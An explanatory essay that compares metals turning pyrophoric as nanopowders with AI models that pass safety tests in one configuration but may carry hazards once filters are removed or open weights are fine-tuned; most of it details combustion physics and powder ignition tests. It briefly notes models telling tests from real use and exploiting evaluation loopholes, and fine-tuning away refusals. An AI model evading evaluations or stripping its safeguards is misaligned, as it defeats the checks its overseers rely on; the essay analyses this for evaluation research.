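# Materials that ignite only as fine powders, and whether AI safety tests can miss hazards in altered models

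## The claim and the terms it needs

A block of iron is safe to hold, but a fine enough iron powder can ignite as soon as it touches air, without a flame or spark. Chemists call a material that ignites this way pyrophoric, from the Greek for "fire-bearing".

The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Classic Chemical Demonstrations* has instructions for showing this to a class. The teacher heats an iron compound in a glass tube until it breaks down into a very fine mixture of iron and iron(II) oxide, covered by the carbon dioxide the reaction gives off. The teacher then pulls out the plug and pours the powder onto a heat-proof mat from about half a metre up. As it falls through the air, the powder glows red hot and turns into red iron(III) oxide. In a similar classroom sheet from the same society, the teacher lets the powder cool before pouring it, so leftover heat from the burner cannot explain the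 glow.

Shende, Doorenbos and colleagues measured how hot such a powder gets in *Pyrophoric Nanoparticles and Nanoporous Foils for Defense Applications*, a paper for a US Army science conference in 2008. They made fine iron in a furnace, cooled it under hydrogen or nitrogen, and took its temperature with an infrared thermometer as they exposed it to ordinary air. It reached about 800 °C in less than a second. The paper also remarks in passing that iron is "the structural backbone of our industrial infrastructure".

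The claim applies this contrast to artificial intelligence. When developers and outside evaluators test an AI model for dangerous abilities, they have to test it in a particular configuration. The claim is that a model they judge safe in one configuration may have hazardous capabilities in another, and that the behaviour of iron gives some reason to expect this.

Two model configurations come up repeatedly. A base model has been trained only to predict text. One example is Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, which the French company Mistral AI published in 2025. A default deployment is a model as its developer offers it to users, with its usual training, safeguards and tools. ChatGPT on OpenAI's website is an example.

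The difference between configurations already matters in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with input from more than 100 experts, reports that several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025. They did so after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Their decision was about the models with those safeguards. A copy without them is another configuration, and someone would have to judge it separately or assume that the first judgement carries over.

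### Pyrophoric, bulk, hazard

"Ignites in air" needs a time limit and a limit on quantity. A large pile of an ordinary combustible powder can heat itself during long storage until it smoulders, as Lemkowitz and Pasman (2014), in *A Review of the Fire and Explosion Hazards of Particulates*, explain: the surfaces of the grains oxidise slowly, and the pile produces heat faster than it loses it. Nobody would call that powder pyrophoric. The definition in the United Nations' *Pyrophoric solids* (2013), a chapter of the international system for classifying chemicals, excludes such cases. A solid is pyrophoric if, even in small quantities, it is liable to ignite within five minutes of coming into contact with air. (Gases have a different criterion, ignition at or below 54 °C.)

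The European Union's version, in reachonline.eu's *Classification criteria*, uses the same five-minute limit and has only one category. A powder that ignites in under a second therefore gets the same label as one that takes four minutes, and a powder that takes six minutes is not in the class, however hot it burns.

A bulk material here means solid pieces large enough that a negligible share of the mass is at the surface, such as a block, a nail or a girder. A nanoparticle is a particle about 1 to 100 nanometres across, and a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Smaller particles ignite more easily because they have more surface for their weight, according to the information site nanopartikel.info. "Finely divided" is a looser term than "nanoparticle", since some powders with grains well above 100 nanometres are also pyrophoric. Some metals, including cerium, potassium and caesium, can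 ignite in air even as solid pieces.

Safety work distinguishes hazard from risk, though everyday speech mostly does not. Hazard is the potential to cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely the harm is. Lemkowitz and Pasman apply this distinction to powders. They say a powder's hazard depends on its own properties, including its chemical composition and the distribution of its particle sizes. Grinding a metal therefore changes its hazard. The risk also depends on external factors, such as how much powder there is, how strong the container is and how well the plant is managed. Fine iron powder sealed in a jar of argon, a gas that does not react with iron, is as hazardous as the powder on the teacher's mat, but the risk is small as long as the jar stays sealed.

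Usage in AI is similar but not identical. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the chemists do, as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. But they define a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, while Lemkowitz and Pasman mean the potential itself. The comparison between iron and AI needs the chemists' sense because it is about a potential that a thing has in one form and may lack in another. Bengio and colleagues also call an AI system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, which is nearer to a statement about risk than about hazard. A developer who calls a deployed chatbot safe in that sense could be right even if the underlying model is quite hazardous, in the way that the sealed jar is safe.

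### Where the general statement about materials comes from

The comparison usually starts from a claim that covers more than iron: many materials that are neither pyrophoric nor even combustible in bulk become pyrophoric as nanoparticles. This claim comes from an online encyclopedia's entry on pyrophoricity, where it is one item in a long list of pyrophoric materials. The item gives no example, no number of materials, and no particle size at which the change begins. A separate item names metals that are pyrophoric when finely divided, including iron, zirconium, titanium and tungsten.

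The sentence has one reference, to "Pyrophoric Nanomaterials" by Chris Haines, Lauren Morris, Zhaohua Luan and Zac Doorenbos. It is the fifth chapter of *Energetic Materials* (2017), a book on explosives, propellants and related substances by Boddu, Damavarapu and colleagues. The reference covers all 36 pages of the chapter without identifying a specific passage.

Haines and Doorenbos also worked on the 2008 iron experiments, so the general statement is directly connected to people who have made such material and watched it burn. In those experiments, Shende and colleagues wanted to make flares, including decoys for low-flying aircraft, and they varied their recipes to get the temperature they needed. Researchers with that aim choose materials that ignite and prepare them so that they will. Their results are good evidence that some metals behave this way, but much weaker evidence for the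 word "many", which is a claim about how common the behaviour is among materials in general.

The encyclopedia's phrase "nor even combustible" makes sense for materials like iron, where it describes how a solid piece behaves. An iron block does not keep burning when someone holds a match to it, but iron can combine with oxygen and give off heat. Lemkowitz and Pasman note that most materials can burn under the right conditions if they have not already oxidised. Quartz sand is already an oxide, so it will not catch fire in air however finely it is ground.

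The argument about AI depends only on there being some materials that are inert in bulk and pyrophoric as powders, not on the broad version of the claim, and iron is a sufficient example.

### Weights, base models and deployments

On the AI side most of the vocabulary describes stages in making a model, or what people do with it afterwards.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. A modern language model has billions of them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and software to run them has a working copy of the model.

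Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as the first stage of training and the one that takes the most computing power, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. The result is the base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions of the same sort, because its training text also contains lists of questions. It has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

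Post-training follows and turns a base model into something like an assistant. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they prefer. This is partly meant to shape behaviour, including which requests the model declines, but it can also change what the model is able to do. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in what AI systems can do increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer.

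Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The term causes some confusion because it covers both what developers do during post-training and what other people do to the same models later, perhaps to improve their legal drafting or remove their refusals. The later fine-tuning matters more to whether a test result still holds, because it can happen after the tests are over.

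In a default deployment, a developer typically combines the model's weights with content filters and a user interface to produce a chatbot, and may add tools such as web search. The filters are separate software that can block a harmful answer without changing the model.

With a service like ChatGPT, users reach the model only through the deployment. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes the weights as downloadable for "local deployments", meaning on machines that users control. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the developer's filters or fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In the OECD data for April 2025, open-weight models made up over half of the commercially available models.

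A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. Examples include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Bengio and colleagues include the words "in specific conditions" in their definition of capabilities, so a result applies primarily to the conditions of the test. How hard an evaluator has to try before concluding that a model cannot do something is a separate and difficult question.

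### The argument in steps

No published author seems to have compared pyrophoric powders with AI models, at least not in an argument with stated premises. The version below reconstructs the steps needed to get from iron powder to the claim about AI.

1. Some materials that are inert in bulk ignite in air when finely divided.
2. So a verdict on the hazard of a material in one form need not hold for the same material in another form.
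3. An AI model, like a substance, can take several forms.
4. Some altered forms of a model are more hazardous than the form that evaluators tested.

Therefore, a test of one form of a model can miss a hazard that another form has.

For a model, "form" here means roughly one configuration in which someone can run it. The term covers very different kinds of change, including removing a content filter, which leaves the weights as they were, and fine-tuning, which alters them.

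Premise 2 is easy to overstate. Suppose a chemist leaves a block of iron on a bench for five minutes and notes that it did not ignite. That note remains correct. Premise 2 implies only that the chemist can't copy it onto the label of a jar of iron powder without a further test. The premise is compatible with the copied note being true for many materials, as it would be for sand.

Premise 4 is the only factual claim about how AI models differ from one form to another, and experiments on models have to settle it. It is also about hazard in the sense above, so a case where more people get access to an unchanged model would not support it, because wider access raises the risk but does not change the hazard.

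The conclusion is that safety tests can miss hazards in altered models. It includes no estimate of how often this happens, and it does not imply that any particular model that passed its tests is dangerous when altered.

This worry also differs from one that Bengio and colleagues raise. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. That problem can arise even when the tested and deployed models are identical. In the argument from iron, the test may be entirely accurate about the tested model, and the problem arises when someone runs a different form of it.

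## Why a metal can ignite as a powder but not as a block

Iron powder is enough to make premise 1 true. The reason it is true also matters, because the comparison with AI could depend on whether grinding adds something to the metal or releases something that was already there.

Oxygen reacts with metal at the surface, and the reaction produces heat. Some of the heat warms the metal, and the surrounding air carries the rest away. Hot metal reacts faster than cold metal, so if the reaction produces heat faster than the air removes it, the particle heats up faster and faster. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and *A Quantitative Analysis of the Ignition Characteristics of Fine Iron Particles* (2021) uses it as the criterion for ignition.

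Calculating a particle size from this is much harder. Most of the theory is about aluminium, which manufacturers add to rocket propellants and explosives. Even for aluminium, Ermoline (2018), in *Thermal theory of aluminum particle ignition*, described the ignition of large particles as well understood but knew of no satisfactory theory for particles of a few micrometres or less (a micrometre is 1,000 nanometres).

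### Surface per gram

The quantity people usually start from is the specific area, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Primer on Spontaneous Heating and Pyrophoricity* (2014) defines as surface area per unit weight. A sphere of diameter D and density ρ has a surface of πD² and a mass of ρπD³/6. Dividing one by the other gives

specific area = 6/(ρD)

and a cube of side D happens to give the same formula. Aluminium has a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, so a 1 cm cube has about 0.0002 m² of surface per gram, roughly a large thumbnail. The same gram as spheres 100 nm across has 22 m², roughly the floor of a living room. The diameter has gone down by a factor of 100,000 and the surface has gone up by the same factor.

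Real powder can come fairly close to the formula's values. Krietsch, Scheid and colleagues, in *Burning and Explosion Properties of Metallic Nano Powders*, measured 18.4 m² per gram for aluminium with particles of 90 to 110 nm, where the formula gives 20 to 25. The formula assumes smooth, separate spheres of pure metal. Real particles touch each other and have a coating of oxide, which is denser than aluminium, and both lower the measured area a little. The formula is less accurate for an aluminium powder with a median diameter of about 4 micrometres, giving 0.56 m² per gram where Krietsch and colleagues measured 2.0. That powder probably also contained much finer grains, which add a lot of surface for little mass.

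The "size" of a powder can mean the size of its particles or of the clumps they form. In the same measurements, the 100 nm particles had stuck together in clumps about 4 micrometres across, so by clump size the fine powder was as coarse as the other one. But the clumps were full of pores and cavities, and they had about nine times as much surface per gram as the coarse powder. Clumping therefore does not undo the effect of fine division, at least on surface area.

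One can also count atoms. If d is the diameter of an aluminium atom, about 0.286 nm, then the atoms below the outermost layer fill a sphere of diameter D − 2d, and the share of atoms in the outermost layer is

f = 1 − (1 − 2d/D)³

| Aluminium piece | Surface per gram | Share of atoms in the outermost layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, 1 cm | 0.0002 m² | about 1 in 6 million |
| Sphere, 4 micrometres | 0.56 m² | 0.04% |
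| Sphere, 100 nm | 22 m² | 2% |
| Sphere, 32 nm | 69 m² | 5% |
| Sphere, 10 nm | 220 m² | 16% |
| Sphere, 1 nm | 2,200 m² | 92% |

(The last row is only indicative. A particle 1 nm across is three or four atoms wide, and treating it as a smooth ball is generous.)

Atoms at the surface of a metal are held less tightly because they have fewer neighbours, but this can't be the main reason why powders with grains of 50 nm or more catch fire. In *Modeling the effect of particle size on the activation energy*, Phuoc and Chen (2012) used a model based on this looser binding to calculate how the size of an aluminium particle changes its activation energy, the barrier that atoms have to get over in order to react. Above 50 nm, size made little difference. At about 5 nm and below, the barrier could drop to between 20% and 50% of its value in bulk metal, so looser atoms might help the very smallest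 particles ignite. Even then, the lowest ignition temperature they calculated was 800 K (about 530 °C), far above room temperature.

### The heat balance

The main reason has to do with how much metal there is to warm up. In simplified form, the equation that Ermoline uses for a single particle is

m c dT/dt = G − L

The left side is the particle's mass times its specific heat times the rate at which its temperature rises. G is the heat oxidation releases each second, and L is the heat the particle loses each second to the gas and by radiation.

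G is proportional to the surface area, and so to D², while the mass is proportional to D³. Forming a layer of oxide of a given thickness therefore warms a small particle much more than a large one.

Suppose that the outer 2 nm of a piece of aluminium turn to oxide and that no heat escapes. *Reactive self-heating model of aluminum spherical nanoparticles* (Martirosyan and Zyskin, 2012) gives the heat of oxidation as about 24 kilojoules per gram of aluminium. (Standard tables give nearer 31, but the lower figure is enough here.) In a 1 cm cube, the outer 2 nm are about a millionth of the metal, and the cube warms by 0.03 °C. In a 100 nm sphere, they are 11% of the metal. Oxidising less than 3% releases enough heat to bring the rest to its melting point of 660 °C, so the sphere melts with plenty of heat to spare.

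Of course heat does escape, and here the usual explanation, that more surface means easier ignition, runs into trouble. Around an object that is large compared with the distance a gas molecule travels between collisions, the air behaves as a continuous fluid. The heat loss is then

L = 4πkr(T − T₀)

where k is the thermal conductivity of air, r the particle's radius, T its temperature and T₀ the temperature of the air. The loss goes as D, and the heat release goes as D². So making the particle smaller reduces the heat release more than the heat loss, and on this count alone a small particle should be harder to ignite than a large one. *The ignition of fine iron particles in the Knudsen transition regime* (2023) describes exactly this effect for iron, along with an effect that works against it: larger particles grow a thicker oxide layer before they get hot, and the thicker layer slows the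 reaction.

For large particles the two effects cancel. The metal in Ermoline's model oxidises by the parabolic law, so its oxide layer grows at a rate inversely proportional to the layer's thickness. To warm by, say, 500 degrees, a particle has to grow a layer whose thickness is proportional to D. By then, the reaction rate per unit area is proportional to 1/D. The surface area is proportional to D², so the total rate of heat release is proportional to D, as is the rate of heat loss. According to *A Quantitative Analysis of the Ignition Characteristics of Fine Iron Particles*, this is why the ignition temperature of iron particles hardly depends on their size once they are large enough.

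For very small particles the cancellation fails, because the air no longer behaves as a continuous fluid. Individual air molecules hit the particle, pick up some heat and fly off. The heat loss depends on the number of collisions, so it scales as D² rather than D. Each square nanometre of the particle's surface therefore loses less heat than the formula for large particles predicts, while the particle still needs only a thin oxide layer to get hot.

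Zarko and Glazunov (2020), in *Review of Experimental Methods for Measuring the Ignition and Combustion Characteristics*, give the particle sizes at which the change happens. They use the Knudsen number, which is the distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the particle's radius. Below 0.01 the air counts as continuous, and above 10 only single collisions matter. In air at normal pressure and 300 K (27 °C), the continuous range ends at particles of about 7 micrometres. By the same rule, only single collisions matter below a thousandth of that size, 7 nanometres. In gas at 3,000 K both limits are ten times higher. At room temperature, a particle of a few tens of nanometres falls between the two limits, where neither simple formula holds. Aluminium seems to become pyrophoric in this size range.

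The accommodation coefficient is the heat a gas molecule picks up when it hits hot metal or oxide, as a fraction of the most it could pick up. Its value isn't well known, and Ermoline tried values from 1 down to 0.01. When single collisions dominate, the heat loss to the gas is proportional to this coefficient, so that range makes the heat-loss side of the balance uncertain by a factor of 100.

Ermoline's model still reproduces the general trend of the experiments, in which aluminium particles larger than 10 to 100 micrometres ignite at slightly under 2,300 K, around the melting point of their oxide. For nanoparticles the ignition temperature drops by well over 1,000 degrees, to near the melting point of the metal, 933 K, and some researchers have found 900 K or even 820 K. The model gives 700 to 1,500 K for nanoparticles. But even 820 K is 547 °C, so these particles would be stable in a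 jar on a shelf. They are stable because they already have an oxide coating.

### What the oxide layer does

Fresh aluminium reacts with air immediately, forming a thin layer of oxide that slows further reaction and nearly stops it at room temperature. Chemists call this passivation. It is the part of the chemistry most readily compared to the refusals that developers train into a chatbot.

In the 1940s, Nevill Mott and Nicolás Cabrera worked out the standard account of how such a layer grows on cold metal. Once a layer exists, aluminium and oxygen can meet only if one of them crosses it. In the Mott–Cabrera mechanism, the aluminium crosses as charged atoms, or ions. Electrons get through the thin oxide more easily than ions do, which creates a voltage across the layer that pulls the aluminium ions outward. The ions move in hops, and the electric field lowers the energy barrier to each hop.

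As the layer thickens, the same voltage acts over a longer distance and the field weakens. The rate of hopping depends exponentially on the field, so growth slows sharply. Martirosyan and Zyskin use a voltage of 0.65 volts, a distance of 0.4 nm to the top of the barrier and a charge of three on each ion. If we approximate the field as voltage divided by thickness, these values imply that a 3 nm layer grows about 500 million times slower than a 1 nm layer at room temperature. At the melting point of aluminium, it grows only about 600 times slower.

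This is why such a reactive metal can be used for saucepans. It is also why ignition depends on the very start of the reaction. If bare metal stays cool until its oxide layer is a few nanometres thick, the reaction practically stops, but if it gets hot before then, the layer never becomes much of an obstacle. A block always stays cool for that long because the heat from forming those first few nanometres of oxide spreads through so much metal.

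Martirosyan and Zyskin calculate that the voltage in a nanoparticle changes mostly close to the metal, so the field there stays nearly constant during the middle stages of oxidation and the oxide layer protects less than the textbook formula implies.

When someone heats a coated particle from outside, the coating eventually fails, and researchers disagree about how. Ermoline reviews the proposed explanations. An early one was that the oxide melts, but later experiments found particles igniting below the oxide's melting point. Rozenband and Vaganova blamed cracks, which form because metal and oxide expand differently. Levitas and colleagues argued that, under rapid heating, the aluminium core swells as it melts, creating stresses of up to 4 gigapascals (about 40,000 times atmospheric pressure) and throwing out tiny clusters of metal that burn very fast. Ermoline argues that the change in heat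 loss may explain much of the drop in ignition temperature, because it produces a similar drop even with an intact coating. That similarity does not prove that real coatings stay intact, though.

### How small a bare particle has to be

The most direct attempt to find the size at which aluminium ignites by itself is a 2013 paper by Sundaram, Puri and Yang, *Pyrophoricity of nascent and passivated aluminum particles at nano-scales*. "Nascent" means freshly made and bare. They balanced the heat from oxidation against the heat the particle absorbs and loses, and assumed that the oxide grows by the Mott–Cabrera mechanism. For bare aluminium, they calculated a critical diameter of 32 nm, the largest at which a particle ignites in air without outside heating.

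Then they gave the particle an oxide layer 0.3 nm thick, about the thickness of a single atom, and the critical diameter fell to 3.8 nm. A sphere of that size has about 1/600 the volume of a 32 nm sphere.

Such a thin layer probably has so large an effect partly because the heat from forming it has already escaped. When a bare particle meets air, its first atoms react very quickly and their heat goes straight into the metal. A particle that already has a layer misses this initial heating. By the atom-counting formula, the outermost layer of a 32 nm sphere holds 5% of its atoms, and the reaction of less than 3% was enough to heat the whole particle to its melting point.

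Commercial aluminium powders have much thicker oxide layers, typically a few nanometres, which prevent self-ignition. Manufacturers grow the layer deliberately because freshly made aluminium nanopowder tends to catch fire in air. A particle 3.8 nm across is too small for a 3 nm layer, since its radius is only 1.9 nm.

Earlier calculations gave other sizes. Mohan, Ermoline and Dreizin (2012), in *Pyrophoricity of nano-sized aluminum particles*, predicted that bare particles smaller than about 68 nm would ignite in air at 300 K. They also used the Mott–Cabrera mechanism, with a heat-loss formula for the range between air acting as a continuous fluid and air molecules hitting the particle one at a time. But they assumed that the first molecular layer of oxide forms adiabatically, so all of its heat stays in the particle. The outermost layer of a 68 nm sphere contains about 2.5% of its atoms.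 If these oxidise and no heat escapes, the particle warms by more than 500 degrees before the rest of the calculation begins. If some of that heat escaped, the critical diameter would be smaller.

Irvin Glassman, a combustion scientist at Princeton, had proposed a simpler test in the early 1990s: whether the heat from forming the oxide coat is enough to vaporise the metal left inside. Because the test uses no reaction rates, it is easy to apply to many metals, but it can't account for heat that escapes while the coat forms. It is also stricter than a test for thermal runaway, because a particle's temperature can run away without all of its metal vaporising.

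So the published critical diameters measure slightly different things, and they also differ in whether they include the oxide shell. The sphere in Martirosyan and Zyskin's model has a radius of 25 nm with its oxide and 22 nm without it, so one could give its diameter as 50 nm or 44 nm, and only 68% of its volume is metal. The choice matters more for smaller particles. If a diameter of 3.8 nm includes a 0.3 nm layer on each side, the metal inside is 3.2 nm across and fills 60% of the volume. Some apparent conflicts in the literature arise because one figure includes the shell and another doesn't, or because some particles had no shell at all. For example, Ermoline's 700 K is for coated particles, while Mohan and colleagues' ignition at 300 K is for bare ones. The shell can't explain the gap between 32 and 68 nm, because both figures are for bare metal.

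An experimental value of about 30 nm favours the 32 nm prediction, but the 2 nm difference means little because, as Zarko and Glazunov describe, the size of nanoparticles in an experiment is hard to determine. In one study, a product sold as "50 nm" aluminium averaged 73 nm by number and 81 nm by mass, and the researchers had typically measured only about a hundred particles per sample. Particles also clump together in flight and are nearly impossible to separate completely.

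The models are shaky as well. Martirosyan and Zyskin calculated that their coated particle burns up in 32 microseconds once heated to 750 K. With the older formula for the electric field, they got 2.5 milliseconds. In the limit where the field's pull is weak and ordinary diffusion dominates, they got about 40 milliseconds. When they also left out the particle's self-heating, they got 14 seconds, more than 400,000 times the shortest figure for the same particle.

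They did not calculate the heat loss in detail either. They assumed that the particle keeps 11% of the heat it produces, because that gave a peak temperature near 2,000 °C, as in experiments. By their estimate, a particle of this size could lose all the heat of its oxidation to the air in about a hundred-millionth of a second. But this estimate uses the formula for continuous air, so the real loss is probably slower for such a small particle. They also point out that the times are very sensitive to the energy barriers they chose.

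Together, the calculations make it likely that bare aluminium becomes pyrophoric at particle sizes in the tens of nanometres, and that a very thin oxide layer is enough to prevent this at nearly any size. The exact thresholds depend heavily on the modelling assumptions.

### Heaps

All these figures are for a single particle isolated in air. People mostly encounter powder in heaps, where the surrounding grains keep each grain warm.

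Plys, Epstein and Malinovic, in *Uranium Pyrophoricity Phenomena and Prediction*, worked out the theory for uranium, which caused many fires in the American nuclear programme. They quote a 1954 report of a contractor that had more than 300 uranium fires in one month. Lathe turnings and briquettes of pressed turnings caught fire thousands of times in storage drums at room temperature.

In a layer of powder the heat has to make its way out through the other grains. If each cubic metre of powder gives off heat at a rate Q, then the hottest point is warmer than the outside by

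ΔT = QL²/(2k)

where k is now the thermal conductivity of the powder and L is the distance the heat has to travel, for instance the depth of a layer on an insulating base. Doubling the depth makes the hottest point four times as much warmer. Q is proportional to the surface area in each cubic metre, and so to 1/D. But Q also rises steeply with temperature, and this produces a threshold. Plys and colleagues reduce the problem to the condition

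x·e^(1−x) = B

Here x measures how much warmer the hottest point is, and B combines the surface area, the depth, the conductivity and the speed of the reaction. The left side has a maximum of 1, at x = 1. If B is below 1, the powder settles at a steady temperature slightly above room temperature. If B is above 1, no steady temperature exists, and the powder heats up until it ignites.

The powder warms very little before it reaches the threshold, so the approach is hard to notice. At the reaction rate that Plys and colleagues use for uranium in dry air, the hottest point of a layer at the threshold is only about 11 degrees warmer than the room.

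They checked the theory against a 1951 report by Hartman and colleagues that a 5-gram sample of uranium hydride powder, with grains of about 1.85 micrometres, had ignited on a small disc in a laboratory. The theory predicts ignition at room temperature once the layer is about 7 mm deep, which fits a small pile on a disc the size of a dime. The agreement is only approximate because Hartman's temperature and humidity are unknown.

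These grains are nearly sixty times as wide as the 32 nm limit for bare aluminium. Part of the difference comes from the material. The reaction rates that Plys and colleagues use for uranium don't depend on the thickness of the oxide, so in their model the metal never passivates. The depth of the powder layer matters too, so the same powder could be below the threshold as a thin dusting and above it as a pile. A safety officer can therefore learn little about a jar of powder from the critical diameter of a single particle. The relevant "form" of a metal includes the coating and arrangement of its grains as well as their size.

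The slow self-heating of large stored piles also depends on the balance between heat production and heat loss. Many of the uranium drums may be examples of this self-heating rather than of pyrophoricity.

### Energy and rate

Grinding a metal increases its surface area, so the metal reacts faster and the heat from the reaction has less metal to warm. Grinding barely changes how much energy the metal can release.

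Making new surface takes some energy, which the powder stores. For aluminium, this is roughly 1 joule per square metre. A gram of 100 nm spheres has 22 m² of surface, so it stores about 22 joules. Grinding therefore adds about 0.1% to the 24,000 joules or more that the same gram releases when it oxidises.

The other 99.9% of the energy was already in the block. Metals burning in pure oxygen release 5 to 12 times as much heat as the same volume of explosives such as TNT, according to *Nanoenergetic Materials*, a 2024 review. This comparison favours metals, because explosives contain their own oxygen and metals need an outside source. By this measure, an aluminium saucepan contains more energy than the same volume of TNT. It is safe on a stove because its oxide layer keeps the reaction extremely slow, and the rest of the pan and the surrounding air easily absorb the little heat it produces.

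High energy content and the large surface area of a powder do not guarantee that it will ignite easily, either. Boron, which the review counts among the metallic fuels, has the highest energy per volume of any of them. Yet boron particles ignite only at 1,500 to 1,950 K, whatever their size. Boron oxide melts at 723 K, well before the boron ignites, and the liquid coats the particle and keeps oxygen out.

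However, extra surface only speeds up the release of heat from oxidation, so grinding cannot make a metal pyrophoric if its oxidation releases no heat. Gold, for example, does not burn in air because its reaction with oxygen releases no useful heat. This is true even of gold leaf, which is only about 100 nm thick and has an enormous surface area for its weight.

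## Which fine powders ignite in air, as measured

The theory explains how a metal can be pyrophoric as a powder, but not how many materials behave this way. Most of the measurements are on metals, and only a minority of the nanopowders tested ignited on their own. Even two powders of the same metal have differed, with one igniting and the other not.

### Five metals at BAM

The most useful tests come from Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM). Krietsch and colleagues, whose surface areas for aluminium appeared above, tested nanopowders of five metals there. They kept each powder under nitrogen until shortly before its test. They used the United Nations test with the five-minute limit to find out whether each powder was pyrophoric. In a separate test, they lit one spot of a powder layer and watched whether the fire spread. They also blew each powder into a steel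 sphere as a cloud, set it off with chemical igniters and recorded how far the pressure rose.

| Metal | Particle size | Size of clumps | Pyrophoric? | Layer lit at one spot | Highest pressure rise in the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium | 60–80 nm | not measurable | yes | flame across the sample in under a second | not measurable |
| Iron | 50–70 nm | 5.3 µm | yes | burns with flame or sparks | not measurable |
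| Aluminium | 90–110 nm | 4.0 µm | no | burns with flame or sparks | 9.7 bar |
| Zinc | 90–150 nm | 5.3 µm | no | smoulders | 4.3 bar |
| Copper | 50–70 nm | 6.7 µm | no | smoulders | 0.3 bar |

The titanium powder has no measured clump size because it caught fire inside the instrument that measures clumps. In the burning test, it passed 2,000 °C, the highest temperature the infrared camera could record.

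The aluminium and zinc in the table were coarser than the iron, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the metal from that of particle size. Other BAM tests, reported by Krietsch, Romahn and colleagues (2013) in *Modified Setup of 20-L-Sphere for the Determination of Safety Characteristics*, compared iron and aluminium powders that both had particles of 90 to 110 nm. Only the iron ignited on contact with air, although it had 7.6 m² of surface per gram, less than half as much as the aluminium. Surface area therefore can't be used to rank different metals by how readily they ignite in air.

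*Ignition Temperatures and Flame Velocities of Metallic Nanomaterials* (Krietsch, Reyes Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of aluminium down to 18 nm, and a cloud of the 18 nm powder still needed a furnace at 440 °C to ignite. This is consistent with the 32 nm limit calculated for bare particles, because the powder was denser than pure aluminium, which suggests that it had an oxide coating. Both iron powders in the same study "sometimes" ignited without an ignition source, so a "yes" in the table above may stand for a powder that doesn't ignite every time.

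Copper's result was the surprising one among the five. *Explosion temperatures and pressures of metals and other elemental dust clouds* (Cashdollar and Zlochower, 2007) describes attempts at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to ignite clouds of 19 elements as ordinary micrometre dusts. Copper grains of about 30 µm would not burn even with a 5,000-joule igniter, and neither would nickel, molybdenum or lead. BAM's copper nanopowder smouldered once someone lit it, so the finer grains had made copper combustible but not pyrophoric.

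The copper cloud barely exploded, with a pressure rise of only 0.3 bar. In 2020, Krietsch and colleagues got no explosion from copper of the same nominal size at concentrations below 1,000 grams per cubic metre.

Krietsch and colleagues also point out that only copper's behaviour was new among the five. Safety engineers already knew that metal powders with grains of a few micrometres could be highly reactive and even pyrophoric.

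### Same metal, different result

Dastidar, Boilard and colleagues (2013), in *Explosibility of Nano-Sized Metal Powders*, screened more materials, testing 17 nanopowders of 14 elements, nearly all of them metals. Only one, a copper powder with a nominal size of 25 nm, ignited as soon as they took it out of its container. Chromium and titanium ignited when a blast of air dispersed them, but this is weaker evidence of self-ignition because friction or static sparks may have set them off. Nickel became warm in the air but did not catch fire. The three iron powders did not ignite until the igniters fired.

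Tungsten did not explode even with igniters, although Cashdollar and Zlochower had ignited tungsten with grains of up to 1 µm. This is the opposite of what we would expect if finer powders were always more dangerous, but the two laboratories used different equipment, so the difference may not come from the powders.

BAM found that iron was pyrophoric and copper was not, while Dastidar and colleagues found the reverse. Particle size could explain the copper results, since BAM's particles were at least twice as wide and Krietsch and colleagues expected that more materials might prove pyrophoric far below 50 nm. Size is a poor explanation for the iron results, because one of the iron powders that did not self-ignite had particles of 40 to 60 nm, slightly finer than BAM's. However, Dastidar and colleagues took their sizes from the manufacturers without checking them. A thicker oxide coating on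 their iron would also explain the difference, but this is a guess.

A Russian study shows more directly that particle size alone doesn't determine whether a powder ignites in air. Alymov, Rubtsov and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Production Conditions on the Size of Copper Nanoparticles*, compared two copper nanopowders they had made in different ways. One had about 45 m² of surface per gram, almost four times as much as the other. By the formula for smooth spheres, these surface areas correspond to particles about 15 nm and 60 nm across. The coarser powder was pyrophoric, but the finer one was stable in air even though it contained almost no oxide.

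The finer powder was safer to leave on a bench than the coarser one, but when the researchers lit it, it burned about four times as fast, at 1.3 mm per second compared with 0.3.

### Igniting, being easy to ignite, and exploding violently

These copper results are compatible because a powder can be more dangerous in one way without being more dangerous in another. Besides self-ignition, powders differ in ease of ignition, which is how weak a spark or how cool a hot surface can set them off, and in severity, which is how high and how fast the pressure rises once a cloud of the powder is burning. Premise 1 is about self-ignition, but much of the evidence people cite for the danger of nanopowders is about ease of ignition or severity.

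Powders generally ignite more easily as their particles get smaller. In the figures that Krietsch and colleagues collected in 2020, a cloud of zinc with 160 µm grains ignites at 830 °C, and one with grains under 10 µm ignites at 570 °C. Their own zinc nanopowder ignited at 300 °C. Dastidar and colleagues cite measurements by Wu and colleagues in which 45 µm titanium grains needed a spark of 21.9 millijoules to ignite, and 3 µm grains needed less than 1 millijoule. Three titanium nanopowders also needed less than 1 millijoule, so most of the measured drop occurred between 45 and 3 µm, well above nanometre size.

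The trend has exceptions. The coarsest aluminium powder in the 2020 tests, with 200 nm particles, ignited more easily than the finer ones, at a little over 300 °C. Krietsch and colleagues suspect that its unusually wide range of particle sizes was the cause.

Severity behaves differently. Dastidar and colleagues quote a series for aluminium:

| Particle size | Highest pressure rise | Fastest pressure rise |
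|---|---|---|
| 7 µm | 9.1 bar | 1,460 bar per second |
| 3 µm | 9.8 bar | 2,090 bar per second |
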